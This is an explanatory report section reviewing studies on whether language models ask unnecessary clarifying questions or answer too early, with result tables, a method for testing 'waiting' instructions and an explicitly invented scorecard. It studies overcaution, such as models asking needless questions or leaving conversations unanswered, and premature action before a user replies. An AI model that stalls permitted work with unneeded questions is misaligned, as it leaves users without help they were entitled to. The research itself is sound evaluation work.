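*Ask, Relax, or Act?* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models ask unnecessary questions. Its tasks include choosing an apartment for a group when one person's ranking of two apartments is unknown. If the same apartment is best whichever way that person ranks them, the model should choose it. If the best choice depends on the ranking, the model should ask. Each task where the model should choose is paired with one where it should ask, so a model that always asks will get half of these wrong. Other tasks are impossible under the given constraints, and the model should propose changing a constraint.

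In one comparison, the researchers added either a neutral sentence or a reminder that the model may ask for missing preferences or relax constraints when necessary. The prompts already explained when to do each, so the reminder added only emphasis.

| Model (1,080 tasks) | Correct decisions, neutral | Correct decisions, reminder | Changed from wrong to right | Changed from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
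| GPT-6 Astra | 94.8% | 95.2% | 16 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 89.6% | 90.6% | 47 | 37 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 95.3% | 95.9% | 18 | 11 |

All three models improved slightly, but each improvement could easily be due to chance. If changes in either direction were equally likely, splits at least this uneven would occur more than a quarter of the time for every model. The reminder did not make the models ask more unnecessary questions. Unnecessary questions and constraint changes fell slightly, from 52 to 48 for GPT-6 Astra, 92 to 86 for Claude and 50 to 43 for Gemini.

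Specifying what the reply must contain had a larger effect. The researchers compared the original prompts with a version that listed every required field and a third that also asked for evidence, such as the best choice under each possible preference.

| Model (2,160 tasks, % correct decisions) | Original prompt | Required fields spelled out | With evidence as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 92.6 | 94.6 | 97.6 |
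| Claude Sonnet 5 | 85.7 | 90.6 | 94.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.1 | 95.8 | 97.0 |

To supply this evidence, the model has to work out whether the missing information would change the answer. This is close to applying the definition of sufficiency directly, and is far more specific than a reminder that the model may ask questions. But the extra fields and evidence didn't help with every kind of task. For GPT-6 Astra, spelling out the fields lowered accuracy on tasks about constraints until the researchers also asked for evidence.

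The same study gives a reason not to add a waiting instruction automatically: the model may already ask too much and need a different instruction. On the full set of 4,320 tasks with the original prompts, 303 of GPT-6 Astra's 321 errors and 468 of Claude's 551 came on tasks where the model should simply have acted.

### Asking three questions before starting

*Less Back-and-Forth* (Ghosh, 2026) compared three ways of making eight everyday requests to ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. A raw prompt was short and vague, such as "Plan a vacation in Europe". A checklist prompt added details such as the length of the trip, the budget and the format of the answer. A clarifying prompt kept the vague request but told the model to ask exactly three short questions and wait for the user's reply before starting.

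| Prompt | Average score out of 8 | Average turns | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 5.67 | 1.00 | 962 |
| Clarifying questions | 6.67 | 1.96 | 937 |
| Checklist | 7.50 | 1.00 | 683 |

The clarifying prompt did better than the raw one in 17 of the 24 combinations of request and model, and worse in three. The average gain was 1.5 points for ChatGPT and 1.4 for Claude, but only 0.1 for Grok, whose final answers sometimes strayed from the task even when its questions were relevant.

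Including the details from the start worked better still and took one turn. This is weak evidence about the prompts themselves, because the checklist supplied information that the raw prompt lacked. The study is also small, and one person ran and scored all the replies from each model, knowing which kind of prompt had produced them.

### When a prompt is likely to help

One explanation for these results is that a prompt works best when the model only has to check one message once, using a skill it already has, and less well when the model has to repeat the judgement at every turn and then reverse it once the information is complete.

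The best evidence for this comes from Kamiński and colleagues, whose abstain prompt helped all four of their models on single questions, while their ask-when-unsure prompt helped only Granite in conversations. The clarifying prompt in Ghosh's study also fits, since the model had to hold back its answer only once and the prompt specified when to continue.

A follow-up by Li and colleagues gives similar evidence for GPT-6 Astra. The model had to make a request and wait for the reply before acting. It completed 535 of 540 tasks correctly, but the second message explicitly requested the final action, so the model did not have to recognize that the wait was over. Claude completed only 408, and in 74 of the failures it had proposed an action before receiving any reply.

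Granite's 21-point gain in conversations is the largest exception. Better timing can't easily explain it, because the gate with perfect timing raised Granite's score by only 8 points. The prompt probably changed something else, such as the length of Granite's replies or how it used the facts. The result shows that a prompt can improve a conversation, but not that it taught the model when to wait.

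The explanation also doesn't account for prompts that had little effect even on single messages. For example, allowing o3 to ask questions barely raised its score, whereas telling it to ask raised the score greatly. The reminder for GPT-6 Astra, Claude and Gemini also changed little, perhaps because the models were already using most of the skill it could have brought out. A single message is evidently not enough for a prompt to help. The prompt also needs to require a definite step, and the model needs to have an ability that it doesn't already use by default.

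Scoring may also explain part of the contrast, since a model gets full credit for declining to answer an unanswerable single question but not for waiting for more information in a conversation. A fairer test would give the same models the same incomplete problems and instruction, once as single messages and once with the missing detail supplied in a later turn, and score both the first reply and the final answer.

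For now, prompts are most promising in products that always need the same few details, such as a child's weight for a medicine dose. The prompt can name those details, require the model to check for them, and tell it to proceed as soon as it has them. Writing a prompt that works is much harder for an open-ended assistant, which has to judge for itself what might be missing.

### How to test a waiting instruction

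A developer needs a set of conversations with known correct answers, ideally based on real requests to the product. Someone should mark the turn at which each conversation contains enough information to answer. The set should include some requests that are complete in the first message and some that become complete before the user's last message. Without these, an instruction that makes the model wait too long could look harmless. It also helps to include cases with details that nothing in the conversation hints at, like the melting snowballs, and to report them separately because no prompt can be expected to catch them.

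The simulated user must be able to answer questions. *MAIGO* (2026) includes a ready-made prompt for a language model that plays a "lazy" user, who replies briefly and gives at most one new detail at a time. A separate classifier checks whether each reply from the tested model attempts an answer, so premature answers can be counted automatically.

How the test user responds to vague questions can affect the result. The lazy user gives no new detail when asked one, whereas the simulated user of Kamiński and colleagues gives the next fact in the script. A prompt that makes the model ask many vague questions will do better with the second user, so the developer should test with the user that behaves more like the product's customers.

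Each conversation should run with and without the instruction, with everything else unchanged. Four measures cover the main ways it can help or harm:

| Measure | How to count it |
|---|---|
| Premature answers | Conversations with at least one full answer before sufficiency |
| Over-deferral | Conversations with no full answer after sufficiency |
| Final accuracy | Conversations whose last answer is correct, with a missing answer counted as wrong |
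| Number of turns | Average number of user messages per conversation |

Because the same conversations run both ways, the developer can count how many the instruction rescued (wrong before, right now) and how many it spoiled (right before, wrong now). Wu and colleagues show that the change in accuracy is exactly the rescued share minus the spoiled share. A change of zero can therefore mean that the instruction did nothing, or that it helped and harmed equally many users. If b conversations are rescued and c spoiled out of n, the margin of error for the change is roughly

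1.96 × √(b + c) / n.

With 200 conversations, 40 of which change, the margin is about 6 percentage points. With 1,000 conversations and the same proportion changing, it is just under 3 points.

A developer should test several wordings, because the best and worst of the three feasibility prompts differed by almost 14 points for GLM-5.1. The best of several wordings will score well partly by luck, so the developer should choose it on one set of conversations and measure it on another. Running the version without an instruction twice also helps, because it shows how much results vary when the prompt stays the same. The two such runs published for GLM-5.1 differ by 1.2 points.

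The developer should also decide beforehand what result would justify using the instruction. Kamiński and colleagues recorded their criteria before scoring their gated conversations, and they reported a negative result because the gate significantly helped only two of the four models. Without fixed criteria, they could easily have emphasised the two successes.

A test of the prompt should compare it with consolidation, which may fix more errors without making the user wait. In the same study, consolidation beat the ask-when-unsure prompt for all four models, by 1 point for Granite and by 8 to 17 points for the others. For a live product, the realistic comparison is with the version that restates the user's messages before every reply.

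Finally, the tester should read a sample of the failures before blaming the prompt. In the follow-up by Li and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro completed only 6 of 540 tasks, mainly because the scoring program rejected replies that had formatting marks around them. A limit on reply length can distort the results in the same way.

### A worked scorecard

The numbers below are invented to show how a developer might read the results of 200 conversations with a hint, a waiting rule and consolidation before every reply.

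| Invented results (200 conversations) | No instruction | Hint | Waiting rule | Consolidation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premature answers | 150 (75%) | 130 (65%) | 50 (25%) | 150 (75%) |
| Over-deferral | 6 (3%) | 8 (4%) | 40 (20%) | 4 (2%) |
| Correct at the end | 116 (58%) | 120 (60%) | 118 (59%) | 148 (74%) |
| Rescued / spoiled | – | 14 / 10 | 36 / 34 | 42 / 10 |
| Change in accuracy | – | +2 ± 5 points | +1 ± 8 points | +16 ± 7 points |
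| Average user messages | 4.2 | 4.4 | 5.6 | 4.2 |

Neither the hint nor the waiting rule improved overall accuracy much. The hint changed little. The waiting rule prevented two thirds of the premature answers, and when the model answered at the end, it was right 74% of the time (118 of 160), compared with 60% without an instruction (116 of 194). But under the waiting rule the model left 40 conversations unanswered, which cancelled almost all of this benefit.

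The developer could try to improve the waiting rule by marking the end of the request more clearly, for example with a button that the user presses when they have said everything. If the model then answered all 40 remaining conversations and was right 74% of the time, the rule would match consolidation. This assumption is optimistic because those conversations may be harder than the rest. Users would still have to send more messages.

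For a writing or coding assistant, consolidation is the better choice on these numbers, because the user can ignore an early draft. The choice is less clear for an assistant that places orders or gives medicine doses, since consolidation did not reduce premature answers and even one premature answer could do harm. The developer might combine the two in that case, or have the software block the order until it has every required value.
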